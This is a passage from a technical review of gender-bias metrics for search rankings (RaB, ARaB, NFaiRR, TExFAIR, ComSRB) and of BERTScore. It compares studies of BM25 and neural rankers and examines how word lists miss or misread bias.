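The score for a whole list is called Normalised Fairness of Retrieval Results, or NFaiRR. It adds up the neutrality scores with a position discount of $p(i)=1/\log_2(1+i)$ and divides the total by the best one possible:

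$$\text{NFaiRR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)\,p(i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d^*_i)\,p(i)}$$

Here $d^*_1, d^*_2, \dots$ are the passages in a background set, sorted from most to least neutral. In a list of ten, the first result has 22% of the weight and the tenth has 6%, so the weight falls more slowly with rank than it does in ARaB.

Dividing by the best possible total is meant to make queries comparable, since some topics have few neutral passages, but it also makes the score depend on the background set. Rekabsaz and colleagues used the top 200 passages from BM25, a long-established ranker that scores passages by the query words they contain. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) used the whole collection of 8.8 million passages. That collection contains at least ten fully neutral passages, so in this version the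 denominator is the same for every query and NFaiRR is a weighted average of neutrality.

Under NFaiRR, a ranked list is fair only if each passage either balances male and female terms or has few or no gendered terms, so a passage about a woman cannot offset one about a man.

### TExFAIR

Abolghasemi and colleagues object to this last property. They compare two lists for the query "who is the best football player". One has two passages about men and two about women, and the other has four about men. NFaiRR is 0 for both, although most people would probably call the mixed list fairer.

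Their alternative, TExFAIR (term exposure-based fairness), adds up terms over the whole list before comparing the groups. The exposure of group g is

$$E_g=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{n_g(d_i)}{|d_i|}\,p(i)$$

where $n_g(d_i)$ is the number of the group's terms in the passage and $|d_i|$ is the passage's length in words. Each group's share of the total exposure, $s_g$, is then compared with one half:

$$\text{TExFAIR}=1-R\,\Big(\left|s_{male}-\tfrac12\right|+\left|s_{female}-\tfrac12\right|\Big)$$

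The factor R is the share of the total position weight that belongs to passages with at least one gendered term. Without it, a list with one passage about a man and nine passages without gendered terms would get the worst possible score, because all its gendered terms would be male.

TExFAIR treats a list as fair if men and women get equal exposure overall, or if few passages mention either. Because it counts terms, one female name can't offset a passage full of male pronouns, but a passage with many female terms can offset several about men. Suppose a list has four equally long passages, with eight female terms in the third and two male terms in each of the others. The list's TExFAIR score is 0.98, even though three quarters of the passages mention only men.

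### The same lists under each score

Suppose a ranked list has four equally long passages with two gendered terms each, all male in the first and third passages and all female in the second and fourth. With yes/no counts, the gaps are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so RaB for the whole list is 0. RaB for the first one, two, three and four results is 1, 0, 1/3 and 0, which average to an ARaB of 0.33 towards male. Every neutrality score is 0, and so is NFaiRR.

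TExFAIR weights the four positions 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. The passages have the same length and number of terms, so the male share of exposure is 1.5 / 2.56, or 0.586, and the female share is 0.414. Every passage has gendered terms, so R is 1 and TExFAIR is 1 − 0.086 − 0.086, or 0.83.

The table adds some other lists. It uses yes/no counts for RaB and ARaB, and assumes that the background set for NFaiRR has at least four fully neutral passages.

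| Gendered terms in passages 1 to 4 | RaB | ARaB | NFaiRR | TExFAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, female, male, female | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Male, male, male, male | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None, none, none, male | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One male and one female term in each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None in any | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four scores treat a ranked list as perfectly fair if its passages contain no terms from the gendered word list. (TExFAIR needs a convention for this case, since the shares would be 0 divided by 0.) This makes sense for a query about governors if the passages describe only the office. But the scores would be just as good if every passage argued that leadership requires "masculine toughness", provided that "masculine" is not on the word list.

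NFaiRR and TExFAIR differ less than the first row suggests. When the gendered passages in a list all mention the same gender, as in the second and third rows, the two scores are identical, apart from passages with a single gendered term. They differ only when a list contains both passages about men and passages about women.

### The reversal over neural rankers

Neural rankers learn from examples which passages answer a query, instead of relying on shared words as BM25 does. Rekabsaz and Schedl studied whether neural rankers make gender bias worse and concluded that they do. All the rankers they tested showed a male bias on the 1,765 queries, and the bias was generally stronger in the neural rankers than in BM25.

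Later studies with other scores found the opposite. In 2021, Rekabsaz and colleagues reported that all six of their standard neural rankers had significantly better NFaiRR than BM25 on the 215 sensitive queries. Abolghasemi and colleagues then tested ten newer neural rankers on both query sets (they count 1,756 queries in the larger one) and found them significantly fairer than BM25 in 39 of 40 comparisons.

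| Study and score | Queries | BM25 | Neural rankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekabsaz and colleagues, NFaiRR | 215 | 0.786 | 0.813 to 0.854 |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues, NFaiRR | 215 | 0.807 | 0.883 to 0.915 |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues, TExFAIR | 215 | 0.845 | 0.881 to 0.906 |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues, NFaiRR | 1,756 | 0.723 | 0.770 to 0.799 |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues, TExFAIR | 1,756 | 0.748 | 0.752 to 0.773 |

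RaB may disagree with NFaiRR and TExFAIR because it keeps its sign when researchers average it over queries, so opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose BM25 returns four passages about men and six neutral ones for one query, and four about women and six neutral ones for another. Its RaB scores are +0.4 and −0.4, which average to 0. A neural ranker returns one passage about a man and nine neutral ones for both queries, so its average is 0.1. The neural ranker is therefore more biased according to RaB. But it is fairer according to NFaiRR and TExFAIR, which are both 0.9 for the neural ranker and 0.6 for BM25 if we ignore the position discount.

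This could account for much of the disagreement between RaB and TExFAIR. The two are closely related within a single query. If each gendered passage mentions only one gender, and these passages all have the same length and number of terms, TExFAIR without the discount equals 1 minus the absolute value of the yes/no RaB. The main difference is that TExFAIR drops the sign before averaging over queries.

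NFaiRR also scores each passage separately, which seems to favour neural rankers further. On the larger set of queries, their average advantage over BM25 was 0.062 by NFaiRR but only 0.016 by TExFAIR. On the 215 sensitive queries, it was 0.091 by NFaiRR and 0.049 by TExFAIR. The gap is probably wider under NFaiRR because neural rankers return fewer passages with an uneven mix of gendered terms, and every such passage lowers a ranker's NFaiRR score. Some of BM25's uneven passages offset each other, which raises its score under TExFAIR but not under NFaiRR.

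The two scores are also only moderately correlated across individual queries. Abolghasemi and colleagues found correlations between 0.34 and 0.55, depending on the ranker and the query set, so one score explains at most about 30% of the variation in the other. ARaB and NFaiRR also give different results for many queries. Klasnja and colleagues ran BM25 on the 1,765 queries and used each score to sort them into four equal groups, from most to least biased. In the two middle groups, only about half of the queries were the same under both scores, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The overlap was greater in the most and least biased groups.

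Better rankers can explain at most part of the newer studies' results. Afzali and colleagues recently scored four older neural rankers on the 1,765 queries, using RaB and ARaB at several cut-offs, and the neural rankers scored higher than BM25 in 62 of 64 comparisons. Three of the four are types that also appear in the 2021 study, where they had better NFaiRR than BM25. The same kinds of ranker therefore look worse than BM25 on RaB and ARaB but better on NFaiRR, although the two studies also used different queries and the 2021 study had a longer word list.

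But the ranker matters. Afzali and colleagues built their own on a pretrained language model, and before they corrected for bias, its RaB and ARaB were about the same as BM25's. Its scores were higher in seven comparisons, lower in four and equal in five, and never differed by more than 0.003. This is only one ranker, but it suggests that the increase reported in 2020 may not hold for neural rankers in general.

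The differences are also small in practical terms. At a cut-off of ten, the yes/no RaB was 0.048 for BM25 and 0.064 for the most biased of the older neural rankers. On average, BM25's top ten results included about 0.48 more passages mentioning only men than mentioning only women, compared with 0.64 for the neural ranker. The gap between the two rankers is roughly one passage for every six queries.

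Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute BM25's poor NFaiRR to noisier results, which happen to contain more gendered passages for these queries. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they moved the passages that people had marked as relevant to the top of BM25's lists, its NFaiRR rose by 0.023, compared with 0.006 for their BERT-based neural rankers. But on a second set of 30 queries, where almost all results were already neutral, BM25 scored 0.984, better than five of the six neural rankers, and moving relevant passages up lowered its score.

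The most plausible explanation is that BM25 returns more gendered passages, both male and female, than neural rankers do. The gendered passages that neural rankers return lean more strongly male, at least for the older rankers. Reporting both kinds of score for the same rankings would be a fairly easy way to check this, but none of the three studies behind the reversal does so.

### Biased results and biased rankers

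None of these scores separates bias introduced by the ranker from bias already in the collection. Rekabsaz and colleagues point out that if every document that mentions nurses describes them as women, any ranker will return biased results for a query about nurses. They therefore also computed the average NFaiRR over all possible orders of a set of passages. This calculation requires only the average neutrality of the set, because each passage is equally likely to appear at any rank.

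For the 215 queries, the whole collection scored 0.971 and BM25's top 200 passages scored 0.948. All the rankers scored below 0.948, so the collection is not the main source of the low scores. The passages that rankers put first contain more one-sided gendered terms than the rest of the top 200.

This still does not show that a ranker responds to gender itself. Abolghasemi and colleagues tested that directly. They swapped the gendered terms in the whole collection, for example "he" for "she" and "son" for "daughter", ran the rankers again, and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. On one set of queries, BM25 scored 0.973 and three neural rankers scored between 0.951 and 0.960. On the other set, all four scored between 0.971 and 0.976, with BM25 again the highest.

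BM25 had the most biased results but was the least affected by the swap. It looks for the words in the query, and these queries were chosen because they do not refer to gender, so changing "he" to "she" has little effect on its scores. Its results contain male passages because the passages that match the query happen to be written that way. The swap probably understates what neural rankers have learned, as Abolghasemi and colleagues acknowledge, because these rankers may associate words such as "nurse" and "babysitter" with women, and the swap does not change those words.

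Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied where the response to gender arises inside five neural rankers. They used 118 queries, each with documents in a male, a female and a neutral version. They copied the model's internal values from one version to another and measured how the relevance score changed. They traced the difference to the embeddings of the gendered words, from which it passes through a few attention heads (parts of the model that combine information from different words) in the late layers.

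The same heads also respond to words that the query and document share, which complicates measuring bias even in such closely matched documents. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a neutral document with the word "partner" has an advantage over a gendered version because it repeats a word from the query. When Chen and colleagues disabled the heads, the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions did not shrink, and many of the pairs with these gaps had this kind of overlap.

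Studies like this can test whether a ranker reacts to a gendered word, but not whether people who search for something see skewed results, since that also depends on the collection. RaB, NFaiRR and TExFAIR come closer to measuring that skew, within the limits of their word lists.

### Training a ranker to score well

Researchers still rely on these scores. In 2025, Mousavian and colleagues compared CWEx, their own score based on a language model's labels, with NFaiRR. Afzali and colleagues used RaB and ARaB later that year, and a chapter of Abolghasemi (2026), *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, presents TExFAIR again with the same results. Many of the other papers that use the scores propose ways to train or adjust rankers to score better.

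A ranker can raise its NFaiRR by moving passages without gendered terms up the list, even if it finds none that cover men and women evenly. A biography of a country's first female president has a neutrality score of 0 if its gendered terms are all female, the same score as a passage written as if every president were a man. Moving both down improves NFaiRR, but the results then contain fewer women. The ranker could also favour passages with a single gendered term, which fall under the threshold, or passages that express a stereotype in words missing from the word list.

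A ranker can score well without being useful. Randomly shuffling BM25's top 200 passages would be expected to score 0.948, higher than any ranker in the 2021 study scored on the 215 queries. AdvBert, which Rekabsaz and colleagues developed to reduce gender bias, reached 0.931.

AdvBert is a BERT ranker with a second component that predicts from the model's internal representation whether a query and passage are neutral. The ranker learns to predict relevance while making this second component fail. The neutral and gendered labels come from the neutrality score, so AdvBert learns to ignore information that reveals the presence of words on the list, though it does not optimise NFaiRR itself. For the query "how important is a governor?", it moved a passage that repeatedly calls the governor "he" from second place to eighth.

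With this training, the larger of two BERT rankers went from an NFaiRR of 0.854 to 0.931, but its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) dropped from 0.216 to 0.160. MRR is 1 if a relevant passage always comes first, and it falls as the first relevant passage moves down the list. A milder version of the training reached an NFaiRR of 0.900 with an MRR of 0.215. About 60% of the gain in NFaiRR therefore came with almost no measured loss in relevance, which makes it unlikely that the ranker was just shuffling passages. The scores do not show whether AdvBert found more balanced passages or just more passages without gendered terms. The second is probably easier, since about 79% of the training examples counted as non-gendered. Reporting the share of top-ten passages without gendered terms alongside NFaiRR would help distinguish the two.

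*Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2022) targets the word count more directly. Its training objective penalises a ranker for giving high scores to non-neutral passages, and the strength of the penalty is adjustable. The paper reports much stronger reductions in bias than adversarial training achieves, and better relevance for the same reduction.

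An anonymised manuscript, *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, suggests that too strong a penalty can ruin search results. Of the methods it compares, this one, which it calls CODER, reduces measured bias the most. But CODER's MRR on the 215 queries is 0.0014 when only the top ten results count. A ranker would score roughly that if it put a relevant passage third for one query and had none in the top ten for the other 214. The manuscript reports an even lower MRR, 0.0001, for the top twenty, which is impossible for the same rankings because counting more results cannot lower MRR. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, and other settings of CODER might do much better. Still, a ranker could get an excellent bias score while being useless for search.

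Two newer methods do not use the word list as a training target. One, by Afzali and colleagues, uses a language model that represents each word as a mixture of several "senses" and halves the weight of the two senses that most strongly separate pairs such as "he" and "she". Over the top ten results, this lowered term-frequency RaB from 0.064 to 0.053 but also lowered MRR from 0.334 to 0.325.

The method in *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias* gives less weight early in training to examples that are difficult for the ranker, on the theory that biased examples tend to be harder to learn. The paper reports that this reduces bias by up to 95% on the 215 queries, as measured by ARaB and another word-based measure, with little or no loss of relevance. A large reduction in ARaB is hard to interpret without the scores for individual queries, because the average can approach 0 when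 male-leaning and female-leaning lists offset each other.

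## Why word lists miss or misread bias

Scores such as NFaiRR rest on two assumptions: that the gendered terms in a passage show whom it is about, and that an uneven split between them means unfair treatment. Either can be wrong. The table lists six causes of error, each with an example and the neutrality score that example would get. The passage about the patient is real, and the other examples are invented.

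| Cause | Example | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| The text implies the bias without using a listed word | "Nurses should wear light lipstick and smile at the surgeons." | 1 (no terms) |
| A listed word refers to someone other than the subject | A boy comes to a clinic with "his mother", who struggles with "her sons's hair" | 1 (two male, two female) |
| The text quotes or rebuts a stereotype | "It is a myth that women drive badly, and most women drive well." | 0 (two female) |
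| A word has several senses | "The colony dies if the queen dies and no new queen hatches." | 0 (two female) |
| The list leaves out names and non-binary people | "Tom and Jack run the company, and Alex, who is non-binary, answers the phones." | 1 (no terms) |
| Equal mentions carry unequal roles | "The man makes the decisions and the woman makes the coffee." | 1 (one male, one female) |

The sentences about drivers and bees get the worst possible score, although neither is unfair to women. The other four examples get a perfect score, even though readers could reasonably object to the ones about nurses, phones and coffee. The passage about the patient is harder to classify.

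### The patient with "his mother"

Mousavian and colleagues use this passage to show how a word count can miss bias. A program counts "his" and "sons" as male and "mother" and "her" as female, so the terms balance. A language model labelled the passage as male. The researchers consider it biased towards men and say the word count misses this because it splits phrases such as "his mother" into separate words.

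They are right that the count ignores who the passage is about. Changing the people in it makes this clearer:

| Patient and parent | Male terms | Female terms | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy with his mother | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Boy with his father | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Girl with her mother | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Girl with her father | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score depends on whether the parent and the child have the same gender, which has nothing to do with fairness.

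But the original passage is probably not biased at all. It describes one patient, who happens to be a boy, and it doesn't generalise about boys, demean anyone or suggest that girls don't have the same problem. It counts as male-biased only under a broad definition. Mousavian and colleagues instructed the language models to consider a passage neutral if it treats both genders equally or does not focus on either, so almost any text about one man or one woman could count as biased.

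The other example is more convincing. It describes major depression as a condition in which "a man loses his ability" to enjoy things. The text uses men to define an illness that women also have, and a woman looking up her symptoms might reasonably feel left out. All the gendered terms are male, so the word count gives it a 0, and the language model also labels it male. This judgement still depends on context, because the wording would be unremarkable on a page about depression in men.

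A passage about a male patient could still contribute to bias in a list of results. If someone searches for a childhood illness that is equally common in girls and boys, and all ten results describe boys, the list is skewed even though no single passage is. To detect this, a program would need to count patients instead of words, and so work out whom each "his" and "her" refers to.

### Quoted stereotypes and unequal roles

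A text often has to mention a stereotype to reject it. One example passage in Mousavian and colleagues' prompt describes the popular idea that mothers are always happy and fulfilled, then says that "being a mom can be tough". Most readers would take this as criticism of the stereotype, but the prompt gives "Female" as the correct label. A word count would also score the passage as one-sided if the word list included "mom", which occurs twice.

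The example's source helps explain its label. *Grep-BiasIR* (2022) is a collection of 118 queries and 708 documents. Each document has a female, a male and a neutral version that differ only in their gendered words, so the labels record which gender a text mentions, not what it says about that gender. A language model can probably recognise a rebuttal, but it may still label the passage as biased if its instructions and examples treat any focus on one gender as bias.

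Mentioning an opposing view can also improve a one-sided text's score. Another passage in the prompt, labelled "Male", promises seven reasons why men make great entrepreneurs. It first mentions the view that women are better at it and says that female-owned businesses are growing faster. The passage contains three male terms and two female ones, so its neutrality score is 0.8. Without the sentences about women, only "men" would remain, and the passage would look completely one-sided, or neutral if the word appeared only once.

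Unequal roles can appear across a search engine's results as well as within a single sentence. A search engine could return mostly documents about women for childcare queries and mostly documents about men for engineering queries, yet return equal numbers of each overall. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) proposes a measure, GSR, that takes the query into account. To check it, the researchers labelled each document male or female by which gender it mentioned more, and compared these labels with how stereotypically gendered each query was. Search engines with high GSR scores tended to match stereotypically gendered queries with documents about the same gender.

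This captures the link between a gender and a topic, which a plain count misses. It would still not distinguish an article about a woman who runs a construction company from one about a woman who makes the tea there. If both mention only women, both count as female documents for a query about construction.

### Where the words come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. They call the words seeds because researchers use them to specify a concept such as "female" or "unpleasant". Some papers combined several sources of words. Seven papers took words from the texts they were studying, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Three used dictionaries or similar resources, two used crowdworkers, and two used population statistics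 such as census data.

Each source of word lists has its own risks. Crowdworkers can add their own stereotypes, and one list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Population statistics tend to come from the United States, even when the texts do not. A list that worked in an earlier study may not suit a new collection, because words can differ in meaning and frequency between collections.

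Some lists include words that are linked to a group for reasons other than the bias being measured. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so in a test of whether a text associates women with housework, every mention of a mother counts as evidence. A widely used list for unpleasantness includes "cancer", which could make a group look disliked because the texts discuss its health.

To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography. Some lists showed no noticeable difference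 between the genres, and others showed a large one. Some disagreement is unsurprising because one list consisted partly of occupations, such as "nanny" and "counselor", but the scholar could have picked any of the six.

The same problem affects lists of names, which researchers often use to represent race. A list for Black Americans and a list for white Americans both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno tested how well an embedding measure could separate the two lists. The pair scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for lists of career and family words.

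These tests show that a list's name is poor evidence of what the list measures. Because they used embeddings, they do not show how much a simple count of "he" and "she" would change. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a list came from, comparing results with alternative lists, and publishing every word with the reasons for choosing it. They had trouble tracing lists themselves. Some lists existed only in program code, and they never found the full list for one paper.

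The advice has had some effect. *MABPD* (2026) describes a system that detects bias in US political and news text by having language models debate it. The paper explains how its lexicon came about and discloses that 342 of the 793 terms in use (43%) are in the code but not in any released word file. In a test on 1,173 records containing at least one listed term, removing all the scores attached to the terms left 90.7% of the selected evidence unchanged. The test changed the scores but not the words, so it does not answer Antoniak and Mimno's main concern. *MABPD* also cites earlier work in which even trained experts often disagreed about which words are biased.

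Expanding a list automatically adds another source of error. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), a study of South Asian biases in text from language models, began with 301 terms from published literature and added 41 synonyms by hand. A program then found more synonyms and kept those similar enough in meaning, supplying nearly two thirds of the final 923 terms. The list also has 230 to 350 terms for each female identity and 130 to 230 for each male one, a difference the paper attributes to gaps in the literature. With such a list, a raw count could find more bias against women simply because the list has more terms for them.

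### Removing words and comparing scores

Klasnja and colleagues tested how much the scores for ranked results depend on the word list. They scored BM25's top ten results for the 1,765 queries with NFaiRR and both versions of ARaB, using about 400 gendered terms. They then repeated the calculation with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the terms.

The spread of scores across queries changed considerably, narrowing as the list got shorter. NFaiRR was more sensitive to the choice of words, while the ARaB scores were more prone to narrowing. Klasnja and colleagues warn that all queries start to look equally biased when the list has too few words.

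Some of this narrowing is inevitable. When a program searches for fewer words, more passages appear to have no gendered terms, which pushes ARaB towards 0 and NFaiRR towards 1. Random removal is also a harsh test, because it can drop "he" as easily as "abbess". Keeping a random quarter of the male terms and a random quarter of the female terms gives a 38% chance of keeping only one of "he" and "she", and keeping half of each gives a 50% chance. Counting "he" but not "she" would make almost any text look male, but few researchers would use such a list.

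The study's box plots show only how the scores are distributed. Comparing which queries or rankers look most biased under each word list would be more informative, because two lists could give quite different scores and still put the queries in the same order.

The study compares how the scores order the queries. NFaiRR and ARaB shared only about half of the queries in the two middle quarters, and more in the top and bottom quarters. When Klasnja and colleagues compared each query's exact rank, the clearest disagreement was between NFaiRR and the term-frequency version of ARaB. NFaiRR and the yes/no version were closer, but still differed noticeably.

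Any two imperfectly related scores would overlap less in the middle, because a query in a middle quarter can move up or down, while a query in the top quarter can only move down. The weaker overlap there need not mean, as they interpret it, that the scores disagree about less clear-cut queries. Two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of about 0.9 would also share only around half the queries in each middle quarter. These bias scores are probably not bell-shaped, so the comparison is rough, but an overlap of half is compatible with fairly strong agreement. The better evidence of inconsistency is that switching scores can reverse the comparison between BM25 and neural rankers.

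Finally, Klasnja and colleagues asked what else the scores reflect. They used LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in more than 70 psychological and linguistic categories, and listed the five categories most correlated with each score.

| Rank | NFaiRR | ARaB, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male references | Male references |
| 2 | Focus on the past | Female references |
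| 3 | Focus on the present | Focus on the past |
| 4 | Tentative language | Focus on the present |
| 5 | Causation | Tentative language |

NFaiRR seems unlikely to be biased towards men, although the absence of female references from its top five has been taken as a sign that it might be. Swapping all the male and female terms in a passage leaves its neutrality score unchanged. A simpler explanation for the absence is that male terms are more common in the passages BM25 returns, so they account for more of the variation in the score.

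The other categories are more worrying because a measure of gender bias should not depend on whether a passage is about the past. The link with tense may arise because biographies and histories use the past tense and mention more people. The study gives the order of the categories but not the size of the correlations. It reports that all of them are statistically significant, but with 1,765 queries even a correlation of 0.05 would be, so the link with tense could be too weak to matter. LIWC is also based on word lists, so it cannot show whether the scores match anything that readers notice.

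### Lists from language models, checked by people

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tried to build better lists by setting six requirements for each word. It must be a label for a group or its members, be spelled correctly, and belong to only one group. It must not rely on an association, such as "nurse" for women, or be a compound such as "male developer", which a program might count twice. It also must not be a name, because many names are ambiguous.

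For gender, they asked GPT-4.1 for 300 words per group 15 times and got 1,154 different female words and 1,358 male ones. They removed words that did not occur in their text collection and put the most frequent ones into 324 male–female pairs. One researcher then checked the pairs against the requirements and kept 142.

The person therefore rejected 56% of the pairs the model suggested, even after the frequency filter. One rejected pair was "manager" and "manageress", because "manager" can refer to anyone and "manageress" is archaic. Published lists have similar faults. The same check removed 51 pairs (23%) from a widely cited list of 222, which had included animal terms such as "cow" and "bull".

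The final list contained only 56% of the words that survived from the published list. Görge and colleagues argue that this matters little because the words they added appear more often in the collection. The larger weakness is that only one person did the checking, so we cannot tell how often a second person would have made the same choices.

Other attributes were harder to find words for. The model's suggestions for Christianity included "European", and those for old age included "respected". For middle age, only 19 of 100 words were kept, because words such as "parent" fit a wide range of ages. The language limits the list as much as the model does, since English has few words that mean only "middle-aged person".

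Görge and colleagues then tested how many words a list needs. They computed HELM's representation score on a collection of 50 million tokens, starting with the most frequent word for each group and adding the others in order. By 30 words per gender, the change in the score had fallen below 0.00001.

This seems to contradict Klasnja and colleagues, who found that shorter lists change the scores considerably. But Görge and colleagues always kept the most frequent words, such as pronouns, while Klasnja and colleagues removed words at random. The texts also differ in size. A rare word such as "abbess" makes no difference to a count over 50 million tokens, but it could be the only gendered word in a search result about a convent. A short list is probably enough for measuring a large collection but less safe for scoring ten passages.

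A stable score can still miss a lot of bias. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss stereotypes that refer to a group by an unusual slur, and some that span two sentences, such as "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers." The second sentence states the stereotype but contains no listed word.

### What a better list can repair

Careful selection helps most with words that have several senses. The list in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) includes "chick", "queen" and "groom", all of which have meanings unrelated to gender. It also pairs "actress" with "actor" and "ballerina" with "ballet dancer". Anyone who reused the list to count mentions of men and women would count a woman described as an actor as male. Removing such words prevents these errors but also loses the cases where "queen" means a woman, which matter more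 in a collection about history than in one about beekeeping.

Adding words to a list helps with slurs and other labels it lacks, but adding names is less straightforward. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* adds first names to its gendered nouns and titles, which would let a program detect Tom and Jack in the example above. Görge and colleagues exclude names because some, such as "Jordan", do not indicate a gender. Antoniak and Mimno also warn that inferring people's identities from their names can harm those it misclassifies.

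Covering non-binary people takes more than adding words to the lists. The pronoun "they" usually refers to several people, so counting it would mostly add noise. A researcher could instead add terms such as "non-binary" as a third group, but an even split would then mean one third each. Under HELM's formula, a text with equal numbers of male and female terms and no non-binary ones would score 0.33 instead of a perfect 0, halfway to the worst possible score of 0.67. Few people would want every text to mention all three groups equally often, so the researcher would also have to choose and defend a different target.

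No word list can fix errors that depend on how the words are arranged. "The man makes the decisions and the woman makes the coffee" contains the same words as "The woman makes the decisions and the man makes the coffee", so any method that only counts words must give both the same score. The same limit applies to the boy with "his mother" and to most quotations and rebuttals, because their meaning depends on who does what and on whether the writer agrees.

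Insinuation is a partial exception, because a longer list could catch some of it. A researcher could add "lipstick" and count how often it occurs near "nurse". But people can imply the same thing in many other ways, and most mentions of lipstick are harmless, so each added word would catch a few more cases and cause some false alarms.

### Comparing results instead of counting words

Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, measure bias without counting words in the results. Their metric, ComSRB (comparative search result bias), compares the results for a gender-neutral query with the results for male and female versions of it. If the neutral query's results are closer to those for the female version, the ranker leans female on that topic.

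A simple way to make this comparison is to count shared results. If the query "how much do nurses earn" shares seven of its top ten passages with "how much do female nurses earn" and two with "how much do male nurses earn", the lean is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 towards female. This works even if none of the passages contains "she".

The code published with the paper, *search result bias metrics*, contains 280 queries, 35 on each of eight topics. Each query has a version with the gender that people typically associate with the topic and a version with the other gender. The neutral queries draw on a user study by Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023), *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, which examined gender bias in how people phrase searches. People who picture a nurse as a woman may specify "male nurse" but rarely "female nurse", and ComSRB tests whether a ranker's results follow a similar default.

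Ratz and colleagues tested ComSRB on MS MARCO with several neural rankers and compared it with word-count metrics that used 32 words per gender. They conclude that the word counts are highly sensitive to wording and that ComSRB reduces this problem. That is plausible, because ComSRB doesn't count words, so ambiguous words, names missing from the lists and phrases such as "his mother" can affect its result only through the ranker, which has to decide which passages match "female nurse".

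However, ComSRB and a word count measure different things. If every passage about nurses in a collection describes them as women, all three queries might return the same ten passages. ComSRB would then show no lean in either direction, even though the results describe only women. The same could happen with a ranker that ignores the word "male" in a query. ComSRB also doesn't account for the content of the passages, so ten articles that criticise a stereotype could produce the same score as ten that repeat it.

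## How BERTScore and other embedding measures compare meaning

Embeddings let a program compare texts that have no words in common, so they could avoid some of the errors of word lists. BERTScore, the best-known score of this kind, measures the quality of a text, not its bias. Other tools use embeddings to measure bias directly. Some compare how a model answers prompts about different groups, and others place words on a scale from male to female.

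### How BERTScore works

BERTScore compares a candidate text, usually written by a machine, with a reference text. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to recognise paraphrases, which BLEU often misses.

A language model such as BERT first splits both texts into tokens and computes an embedding for each token in its context. The word "bank" therefore gets one embedding in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about money. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between every candidate token and every reference token, and matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision is the average similarity of these matches for the candidate's tokens, and recall is the average for the reference's tokens. If $s(c_i,r_j)$ is the similarity between candidate token i and reference token j, and the texts have m and n tokens, then

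$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j s(c_i,r_j)\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i s(c_i,r_j)\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In slides also titled *BERTScore*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the reference "the weather is cold today" and the candidate "it is freezing today". The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | the | weather | is | cold | today | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
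| it | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| freezing | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| today | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Best match | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | |

Precision is the average of the last column, 0.865. Recall is the average of the bottom row, 0.832, and F1 is 0.85. BERTScore gives credit for matching "freezing" with "cold", which BLEU would not. The matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its best match even if another token is already paired with it. Here "it" is the best match for both "the" and "weather".

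The slides also include a wrong candidate, "the weather is sunny today", which BLEU scores higher than the paraphrase. BERTScore can make the same mistake. If the four shared words each had a similarity of 0.95, the wrong sentence would still score higher than the paraphrase unless the best-match similarities for "sunny" and "cold" were below about 0.44.

### Small words that change the meaning

BERTScore usually agrees with people better than BLEU does. Zhang and colleagues compared both scores with human ratings of individual translated sentences from WMT's 2018 evaluation. BERTScore's F1 correlated more strongly with the ratings than BLEU did for all seven languages translated into English, with rank correlations between 0.264 and 0.550, compared with 0.145 to 0.415 for BLEU.

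BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 can differ greatly in how well they match human judgement. For 12 systems that write image captions, recall had a correlation of 0.89 with one human measure of quality, F1 had 0.32 and precision had −0.11. A paper that reports a "BERTScore" without saying which of the three it used is therefore hard to interpret.

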